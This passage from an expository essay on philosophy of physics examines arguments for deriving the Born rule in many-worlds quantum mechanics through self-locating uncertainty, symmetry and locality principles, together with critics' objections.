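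This is a reasonable reply to the charge of faster-than-light influence. It is less helpful to Sebens and Carroll's account of probability, which requires two subjects who can each wonder where they are, because a purely relational change, such as acquiring an in-law, does not turn one person into two. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *Nonlocal action in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, also warn that an action on one particle can change the global state it shares with a distant partner even when the partner's reduced density matrix is unchanged.

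Local branching avoids the problem of simultaneity. On Wallace's version, as Ney explains it, branching begins where decoherence begins and spreads no faster than light. Light crosses three metres in about ten nanoseconds, so in an ordinary laboratory, light scattered from the detector could easily affect Alice's body long before she is aware of the result. If a difference in her body is enough to make two of her, there will often be self-locating uncertainty even on the local view. But it would be Vaidman's kind, in which the two Alices are in different physical states, and Sebens and Carroll's proof would not apply.

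Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, argues that global branching also destroys the numbers that Sebens and Carroll need. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each has one of a pair of entangled particles that always show opposite spins. Alice measures hers and sees the result, which gives

(1/√2) ( |Alice saw up⟩ |Bob ready⟩ |Bob's particle ↓⟩ |E₁⟩ − |Alice saw down⟩ |Bob ready⟩ |Bob's particle ↑⟩ |E₂⟩ ).

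The minus sign doesn't affect the reduced density matrix of Bob and his particle, which before Alice's measurement has a weight of 1/2 on ↓ and 1/2 on ↑. Gao says that if Bob then splits, each Bob has a particle in a definite state, |↓⟩ or |↑⟩, with no amplitude attached. Under ESP, Bob should rely on local states, which no longer contain those weights.

But the argument from lost amplitudes fails. The reduced density matrix of Bob and his particle, calculated from the whole wave function, is the same after Alice's measurement as before, with a weight of 1/2 on each result. Gao gets a state without a weight by selecting one branch and rescaling it to 1. Sebens and Carroll rule this out in a footnote, which says that a description of a branch must keep its numerical prefactor because without it we could not reconstruct the state of the whole system. ESP also requires Bob to consider every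 subsystem he might be in, so he needs both branches. If rescaling were legitimate, it would also remove the weights from Alice's branches before she looked, yet Gao accepts that ESP gives her the right answer in that case.

Gao also objects that a Bob confined to a single branch could not measure the superposition of both branches. In practice, nobody can do that after decoherence in any version of many worlds. His other objection is that Bob's particle changes physically, relative to each Bob, though nothing has interacted with it. This is harder to dismiss, but it is another form of Kent's question about how a distant event can split anyone.

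### Must an observer carry a record?

Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, goes further and argues that self-locating uncertainty about branches is impossible, even with the sleeping pill. An observer who is uncertain about their branch must be on one without knowing the result, and Gao holds that being on a branch requires their physical state to contain a record of the result. So Gao divides the observer into a memory, which has the record but no beliefs, and a decision-making part, which has beliefs but no access to the record. The decision-making part is in the same state on every branch and so, Gao says, is not on any particular one. The two parts together cannot be uncertain either, because they form a single thinker only if they communicate, and then the observer learns the result.

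The argument depends on the requirement of an internal record, and the case of Dr Evil gives us reason to reject that requirement. Dr Evil and his duplicate are internally identical. One of them is on the moon because his body is there, and nothing in his head has to register it. Likewise, the person who wakes in room A is in room A because their body is there.

Gao considers the reply that surroundings are enough. Gao answers that the surroundings then serve as the memory, so the person and surroundings together contain the information and cannot be uncertain. But the combination of a person and a room has no beliefs. Someone holding a sealed envelope does not know what the letter says just because the person and the envelope together contain the words. Gao thinks that branches are different, because the branch an observer is on is part of what makes them that particular copy. But people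 can fail to know even a fact that is part of who they are, as Dr Evil can fail to know that he is Dr Evil rather than Dup.

An observer's surroundings can therefore determine where she is, as long as there is a separate observer in each place. The sleeping pill case meets this condition because the bodies are in different rooms. Sebens and Carroll's Alice is in the same place and condition on both branches, and only her surroundings differ. Kent asked whether there are then two Alices, and Gao's argument gives no new reason to think there aren't.

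Paul Tappenden has proposed a different view, on which one mind can have several bodies. As Gao describes it, a measurement may split the observer's brain while the mind remains single until the observer becomes aware of the result. Gao objects that such a mind must either have access to the record in a brain, and so know the result, or not be on a branch. This demand for an internal record is no more convincing here than before. A simpler worry is that a mind with a body on each branch seems to be on both, like the professor whose notebook always lies in the same position, so it is unclear what the mind could be wrong about.

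### Betting before the measurement

Even if self-locating uncertainty exists, it begins only after the measurement. David Albert complains that it "comes too late in the game". Peter Lewis says that it seems to be in the wrong place to play any role in decisions.

Sebens and Carroll reply that Alice can use the probabilities her successors will have. Suppose that in Once-or-Twice, before either measurement, someone offers her a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if her particle is down. She gains $30 after "down" and loses $20 after "up". Once the device has measured her particle, each successor who has not looked will give "down" a credence of 1/2, and will value the bet at

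1/2 × $30 − 1/2 × $20 = $5.

The value is still $5 after the measurement of Bob's particle. Until they look, all of Alice's successors will be glad she accepted, so it seems reasonable for her to accept. McQueen and Vaidman reason the same way. They think Albert and Lewis are wrong to look for uncertainty before the measurement, because the numbers then measure how much Alice cares about each successor. She may care more about those with a greater measure of existence.

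Sebens and Carroll admit three gaps in the argument. First, they have no principle to explain why Alice should do what her successors will want. In *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching*, Peter Lewis (2009) points out that self-locating probabilities typically violate "reflection", roughly the rule that your credences now should match those you expect to have later. Dr Evil, like Al, violates reflection if he knows about the duplication in advance.

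Dr Evil can also lose money as a result. Before the duplication, he accepts a bet that will pay Dr Evil $100 and cost Dup $300, because he is certain that he is Dr Evil and so expects to win $100. Afterwards, he and Dup both accept a bet that pays Dup $200 and costs Dr Evil $200, which is fair at even odds. Each of them ends up $100 poorer. Sebens and Carroll do not think that Dr Evil has been irrational. Yet if he had deferred to his successors, he would have refused the first bet, since at even odds they would value it at minus $100. Wallace has proposed principles of consistency over time that would give the result needed in Alice's case, but Sebens and Carroll reject them as stated because they imply that Dr Evil is irrational. Sebens and Carroll do not have the principle they need, which would constrain Alice but not Dr Evil.

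The argument also assumes that each successor cares only about their own branch. If they instead care about the average wealth of all the successors, the bet looks good when there are two successors, because the average gain is $5. After Bob's particle is measured, there are three successors, two of whom have lost, and the average is a loss of about $3.33.

Finally, an observer might see the result at the moment of branching, with no time to be uncertain. Sebens and Carroll think such cases are unusual. They argue that the right decision is the same however short the period of uncertainty, so it would be very odd if the right decision changed when there was no such period.

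Sebens and Carroll regard these problems about decisions as less urgent than the question of whether experiments can support the many-worlds interpretation. If the evidence favours the interpretation and it turns out to imply that people should make different choices, they think people should do so.

### Learning from the result

For testing theories, the uncertainty does not come too late, because scientists need only judge how probable a result was just before they saw it. Suppose Alice knows that somebody has prepared her particle in one of two states. In state A, "up" has a weight of 0.9, and in state B it has a weight of 0.1. She begins with a credence of 0.5 in each. After the measurement, but before looking, she gives "up" a credence of 0.9 if the state was A and 0.1 if it was B. She then sees "up", and Bayes's theorem gives her new credence in A:

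(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

In the same way, a long series of results with frequencies close to those the Born rule predicts can support many worlds over a theory that makes those frequencies improbable.

One might object that Alice has learned nothing about the preparation, because some copy of her was certain to see "up" under either hypothesis. She has discovered only that she is that copy, which is a fact about her own location. Sebens and Carroll reply that evidence about one's location can also be evidence about what the world is like, though they acknowledge that philosophers disagree. Their position is plausible here, assuming there is a copy of Alice who has not yet looked. That copy should think she is much more likely to see "up" if the state was A.

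Wallace once called Vaidman's probabilities "somewhat contrived entities", because the period of uncertainty is usually so short. McQueen and Vaidman answer that tainted uncertainty is everywhere. Someone who has read how an experiment was set up, but not its results, can ask how likely they are to be in a world with a given set of results. Wallace now describes self-locating uncertainty as ubiquitous in a quantum universe, and suggests that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, concern our location in a branching reality.

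However, the calculation above does not work if Alice sees the result at the instant of branching, because "the probability that I will see up" has no clear meaning before the measurement. If she instead used the probability that some successor will see "up", it would be 1 under both hypotheses, and her credence in A would stay at 0.5. Sebens and Carroll suggest that she should update as if she had briefly been uncertain, but they leave a full account to future work.

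## Do separability, symmetry and locality fix the probabilities?

Even if there are two Alices after the measurement, and each can wonder which one she is, Alice may still ask why her credences have to match the squared amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll answer with ESP-QM, on which her credence in a result depends only on the reduced density matrix of herself and her detector. They present it as a less general version of ESP, which seemed reasonable in the case of Dr Evil. But ESP does not apply when a change adds a copy of the agent, such as another Dr Evil on Neptune, and the quantum proof compares situations with different numbers of copies. For example, when "up" has a weight of 2/3, the proof requires Alice's credence in it to be the same whether "up" covers one branch or two.

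### Which places are on the list?

ESP applies only if the list of subsystems covers every copy of the agent, so everything depends on the list. In Once-or-Twice, where a device measures Bob's particle only if Alice's is up, there are two obvious lists:

| Where Alice might be | Before the measurement of Bob's particle | After it | Consequence of ESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches of the reduced density matrix of Alice and her detector | up; down | up; down | Her credences must stay the same |
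| Branches of the universal wave function | up; down | up and up; up and down; down | None, because the list has changed |

Sebens and Carroll hold that ESP applies to any suitable list, so the upper row is enough for them. Someone who counts branches can answer that only the lower row lists real places. Measuring Bob's particle puts a second Alice in the "up" branch of the reduced density matrix without changing the state of that branch, whereas putting another Dr Evil inside the lunar station would change the station. Our conviction that distant events are irrelevant comes from cases like the station, where an observer can't be added without changing the local state.

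Sebens and Carroll recognize that they cannot say the replica on Neptune matters simply because it adds a copy, since Bob's measurement adds one too. ESP-QM never requires Alice to give a new copy zero credence, but they concede that this "does not fully exonerate the principle", which is "not established beyond any doubt". Bob's measurement might turn out to be relevant.

The upper row also has to include the weight of each branch in its state, or Alice's credences could not vary with the weights. Only one of the two conditions that Sebens and Carroll place on states supports including the weight. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so a branch evolves in the same way whatever number multiplies it, and we don't need the weight to predict what happens inside the branch. We need it only to reconstruct the state of the whole. That is a good reason to include the weight in a physical description,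 but we need a further argument to show that it should affect what anyone believes.

Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, conclude that the derivation fails. They argue that ESP-QM is not a special case of ESP, and that only the success of quantum mechanics, including its use of the Born rule, can motivate it. If so, ESP-QM is not a general principle of reasoning and cannot be a basis for deriving the Born rule.

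They seem right that ESP-QM needs support of its own, but it is less clear that only the success of quantum mechanics can supply it. Someone who had never seen experimental statistics could prefer ESP-QM because the reduced density matrix has a definite value, while the number of branches usually does not. That would make ESP-QM a sensible proposal, but a rational person could still decline to adopt it. If its main support is experimental, Sebens and Carroll have shown that a simple assumption leads to the exact formula, but not that reason alone requires the formula.

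### Do reduced density matrices presuppose the Born rule?

Textbooks usually justify reduced density matrices by pointing out that they give the right statistics for measurements on part of a system. Those statistics come from the Born rule. If this is the only reason to think a reduced density matrix describes the state of Alice and her detector, then deriving the Born rule from ESP-QM is circular.

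Sebens and Carroll reply that anyone can calculate a reduced density matrix without interpreting any number in it as a probability. To show that it describes a state, they use their two conditions. While a system A is isolated, its matrix changes according to

ρ_A → U_A ρ_A U_A†,

where U_A represents the evolution of A alone. Nothing about the environment enters the formula, so the matrix is enough to predict what A will do.

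Reconstructing the whole requires more than the separate matrices. Consider two pairs of particles in the states

(1/√2)(|↑⟩|↑⟩ + |↓⟩|↓⟩) and (1/√2)(|↑⟩|↓⟩ + |↓⟩|↑⟩).

Every particle has the same reduced density matrix, with a weight of 1/2 on each result, although the particles in one pair always match and those in the other never do. Sebens and Carroll treat this difference as a fact about how the particles are connected, which their condition allows us to add separately. They do not show that reduced density matrices are the only acceptable way to describe subsystems, but they note that the proof works without these matrices if we assume directly that transformations of the environment do not change Alice's credences.

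This is a good answer to the charge about the matrices, but the charge is harder to answer when it concerns the branches. Decoherence makes the off-diagonal entries very small but not zero, and physicists then ignore them. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask what justifies ignoring them before the Born rule has been derived. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere can use Newton's laws to work out how much this changes the predicted observations. We can likewise work out the effect of ignoring a tiny amplitude if squared amplitudes are probabilities, but until we know that they are, we cannot say what a tiny amplitude means for anyone's observations. Sebens and Carroll call the emergence of branches a question for metaphysics and assume that it has an answer.

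Steeger and Read, in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, try to fill this gap by arguing that Everettians can identify branches using only chances of 0 and 1, and derive the intermediate values later. This makes the argument much less circular. A rule that made probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude would also give tiny amplitudes tiny probabilities, so ignoring such amplitudes does not presuppose the squared-amplitude rule. It still presupposes some connection between amplitude and chance, which the Schrödinger equation does not provide.

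### Sleepers on a circle

McQueen and Vaidman offer a different proof. They use two principles they take from physics to support Vaidman's postulate that the probability of being in a world is the squared size of its amplitude. According to the symmetry principle, whatever happens in a symmetric situation must respect the symmetry. According to "local supervenience", what happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate surroundings.

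Imagine a particle in an equal superposition of three places, A, B and C, spaced evenly around a circle. Alex, Bob and Charlie are asleep, one at each place, in a "ready" room beside a detector. If a detector finds the particle, assistants move the sleeper there to a "found" room that looks the same from inside. The result is

(1/√3) ( |Alex found⟩ |Bob ready⟩ |Charlie ready⟩ + |Alex ready⟩ |Bob found⟩ |Charlie ready⟩ + |Alex ready⟩ |Bob ready⟩ |Charlie found⟩ ).

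The proof then goes as follows.

1. Rotating the circle by a third of a turn exchanges the three places and changes nothing else. By symmetry, each sleeper should give the same credence to being in the "found" room.
2. Exactly one of the three is in a "found" room in each world. The three probabilities must therefore add up to 1, so each is 1/3.
3. Now suppose that, before the particle reaches the detectors at B and C, somebody combines those two parts of its wave function and sends them to a detector at D, where Daniel is asleep. The state becomes

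(1/√3) |Alex found⟩ |Daniel ready⟩ + √(2/3) |Alex ready⟩ |Daniel found⟩.

4. The reduced density matrix at A has not changed. It still has a weight of 1/3 on "found" and 2/3 on "ready". By local supervenience, Alex's credence in "found" is still 1/3, although there are now only two worlds and counting them would give 1/2.

The same reasoning extends to other amplitudes. With N places on the circle, it gives a probability of 1/N to any place with a weight of 1/N, whatever happens elsewhere. If A has a weight of M/N, let the rest of the wave function be spread over N − M other places, each with a weight of 1/N. Those places have a total probability of (N − M)/N, which leaves M/N for A. McQueen and Vaidman appeal to continuity for irrational weights. To cover spin, they describe a device that sends a particle to one place if its spin is up and to another if it is down.

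Step 2 has a gap. Alex has only two successors, one in each room, and the one in the "ready" room is in the same condition whether the particle is at B or at C. By McQueen and Vaidman's own account of the professor and the closed notebook, this successor belongs to both worlds and cannot wonder which one he is in. He therefore has no credence in "Bob found" to add to his credence in "Alex found", and the three equal credences belong to three different people. A small change seems to repair the proof. In the changed version, a single sleeper starts at the centre of the circle, and assistants carry the sleeper to a room where the particle is found. This sleeper has three successors in three places, and one person's credences in the three possibilities must add up to 1.

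The sleepers' bodies end up in different places, so McQueen and Vaidman's proof avoids Kent's objection that there is only one observer. But local supervenience plays the same role in it as ESP-QM does in Sebens and Carroll's proof. Both proofs establish a probability for branches of equal amplitude, then extend it to unequal ones by assuming that the probabilities depend only on the local reduced density matrix. Vaidman had used such a principle before Sebens and Carroll proposed theirs. McQueen and Vaidman justify the assumption by appeal to the locality of physics, while Sebens and Carroll appeal to a rule of rational belief.

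The Dr Evil case shows why locality in physics may not be enough to fix credences. Building a replica of Dr Evil on Earth changes nothing on the moon, yet on Elga's view it should make him less confident that he is on the moon. McQueen and Vaidman recognise that they need a link between physics and credence. They say that Alex can test his probabilities by repeating the experiment and checking the frequencies in his records, which are physical facts about region A.

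### The same proof with collapse

McQueen and Vaidman also give a parallel proof for theories in which the wave function collapses. Symmetry again gives each of the three detectors a probability of 1/3. Local supervenience fails in these theories because a measurement at B can instantly change the state at A, so McQueen and Vaidman replace it with the rule that nobody can send signals faster than light.

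Suppose an experimenter far from A prepares 900 particles, and someone at A will check for each of them at an agreed time. To send a 0, the experimenter does nothing, and the person at A finds about 300 particles. To send a 1, the experimenter combines the parts of each wave function at B and C shortly before the check. If this raised the probability at A to 1/2, the person there would find about 450. Random variation is only about 15 either way, so the message would be easy to read and would arrive faster than light. The probability at A must therefore stay at 1/3.

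McQueen and Vaidman conclude that collapse theories have no special advantage in deriving the Born rule. The two proofs have almost the same structure, but a collapse theory starts with a random event whose probabilities symmetry can constrain. In the many-worlds interpretation, Alex can't get the missing probabilities from his records. If he and Daniel run the altered experiment 1,000 times, every possible sequence of results occurs in some world. Alex's detector finds the particle about 500 times in most of the sequences, but nearly all the weight belongs to sequences where it finds the particle about 333 times. Alex has to know which kind of sequence to expect before he can treat his records as a test.

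McQueen and Vaidman reply that counting worlds is legitimate only when the worlds have equal amplitudes. They compare it with a case in which somebody drops you, blindfolded, at a random point in the United States. You would be wrong to think you were equally likely to be in each U.S. state. That is true because a random drop is more likely to land you in a large state than in a small one, but no random drop places Alex in a world.

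### Nobody throws the dart

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) builds a general argument on this difference. If you wake up without an alarm, you may not know what time it is. This uncertainty is only "superficially" self-locating, because you wake at one time in each possible world, and biological processes determine which. Someone watching you sleep could assign the same probabilities. In "pure" cases, all the possibilities belong to one possible world, and you are unsure only which person in it you are. Dr Evil's case is pure because, although there are physical facts about him and his duplicate, no physical process places "me" in one body rather than the other. The uncertainty of McQueen and Vaidman's sleepers is also pure once they know the full quantum state.

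Adlam argues that reason places no constraint on pure self-locating credences, except perhaps that they obey the rules of probability. Almost all the self-locating uncertainty we meet in daily life is superficial, so our intuitions about it may mislead us in pure cases. On Adlam's view, the pure credences people choose for practical purposes simply express their goals.

Once-or-Twice illustrates the point, even if Alice's only goal is accuracy. Suppose that she wants to minimise her successors' average squared error about whether her particle is down. If she gives "down" a credence of q, the error is q² for each of the two successors on "up" branches and (1 − q)² for the one on the "down" branch. If all three successors count equally, the average error is

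(2q² + (1 − q)²) / 3,

which is smallest when q = 1/3. If they count according to their weights, it is

(1/2)q² + (1/2)(1 − q)²,

which is smallest when q = 1/2. Wanting to be accurate leads Alice to the Born rule only if she already cares about her successors in proportion to their weights.

Adlam also uses Bertrand's paradox, which shows that spreading credence evenly can give conflicting answers. Steeger and Read illustrate the paradox with a factory that makes cubes with sides between 4 and 5 cm. If we spread our credence evenly over the lengths, we expect an average side of 4.5 cm, but if we spread it evenly over the areas of the faces, we expect an average face area of 20.5 cm². These answers conflict because a cube with sides of 4.5 cm has faces of 20.25 cm², and nothing in the principle favours lengths over areas.

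Adlam's conclusion implies that Dr Evil could learn that the philosophers had made a million duplicates of him, remain 99% sure that he was on the moon, and be perfectly rational. Many people will find that harder to believe than ESP. But if the conclusion is right, Sebens and Carroll cannot use Dr Evil to support their principle, because there is no correct answer in his case either.

Adlam and Barandes use this point to argue directly against probability in many worlds. A dartboard looks the same after any rotation, but this does not tell us where a dart will land. If the player favours the upper left, we should expect the dart there. Our expectations should depend on the symmetry of the throw, and we assume that it matches the symmetry of the board only because we know something about how people throw darts. In many worlds, every result occurs and no process selects one, so in their analogy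 there is a dartboard but "there is no one throwing any darts". The symmetries of the wave function are real, but Adlam and Barandes see no reason why they should guide anyone's credences.

This objection applies most directly to McQueen and Vaidman, who begin with the symmetry of the circle. Sebens and Carroll begin by treating a second display as irrelevant. But if nothing selects Alice's branch, a critic can ask why that display is irrelevant to which branch she is on.

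Adlam and Barandes also argue that Everettians cannot simply add the Born rule as a postulate. Branches emerge from the wave function through decoherence and are not basic ingredients of the theory. Postulating their probabilities would be like deriving the existence of tables from chemistry and then stipulating that the tables are yellow. Everettians could instead declare it a basic rule of reason that credences should match squared amplitudes, but they would have no argument to offer someone who refused to follow it.

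Their own account of ordinary probability has a similar weakness. They say we should match our credences to the symmetries of a throw because we will then, with high probability, make accurate predictions. This also uses probability to justify probability. Someone who believes in a single world cannot prove to a sceptic that improbable runs of bad luck will not happen, but does have an unknown result to predict, and can explain the odds by a chancy process or by ignorance of the details. An Everettian who knows the whole wave function has no unknown result to predict and cannot explain the odds in either of these ways.

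### Branch weight as objective chance

Some Everettians reply that probability does not require anything to select a result. Steeger and Read explain that philosophers often define chance by what it does. Chances correspond roughly to the frequencies we observe, and rational people match their credences to them. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), Wallace argued that branch weights guide rational credence as chances should, and so are objective chances.

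Steeger and Read develop the idea without relying on uncertainty to fix the probabilities. We can resolve the paradox of the cubes by finding out how the factory works. If an imprecise machine cuts one rod, and the factory then makes eleven near-perfect copies to complete the frame, the chances depend on how the machine cuts rods. Steeger and Read propose that chances in general depend on the physical facts relevant to the frequencies, and that they must respect the symmetries of isolated systems. In the many-worlds interpretation, the isolated systems are branches. They think that Wallace, Sebens and Carroll, and McQueen and Vaidman could adopt this approach with few changes to their proofs.

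This gives the symmetries a physical role without requiring anyone to throw a dart. But the comparison with the factory is imperfect, because the factory produces one series of cubes, with one set of frequencies, while repeated quantum measurements in many worlds produce every possible set of frequencies. The weights match the frequencies only on branches that together have most of the weight, and we need a reason to expect to be on one of those branches.

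McQueen and Vaidman point out that collapse theories also allow misleading runs of results, and that experimenters who see the wrong frequencies in the laboratory could still discover the Born rule by explaining why the sky is blue. Air molecules scatter blue light with a much higher amplitude than red light, and the Born rule connects that amplitude with what we see. This might help people whose bad luck was confined to the laboratory, but not people in worlds where the sky was misleading too. McQueen and Vaidman can only answer that such worlds might not support life or allow anyone to construct a reasonable theory.

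Everettians might accept the link between weight and credence without a proof, as part of the best available theory. Wallace (2026) argues that no existing alternative to many worlds can reproduce the full empirical content of modern quantum mechanics. Adlam and Barandes reply that the best available explanation may still be too poor to believe, and that physicists should then look for a better one. The comparison with alternatives also depends on the dispute over the Born rule, because most of the empirical content of quantum mechanics consists of probabilities, and many worlds reproduces these only if branch weights tell us what to expect.
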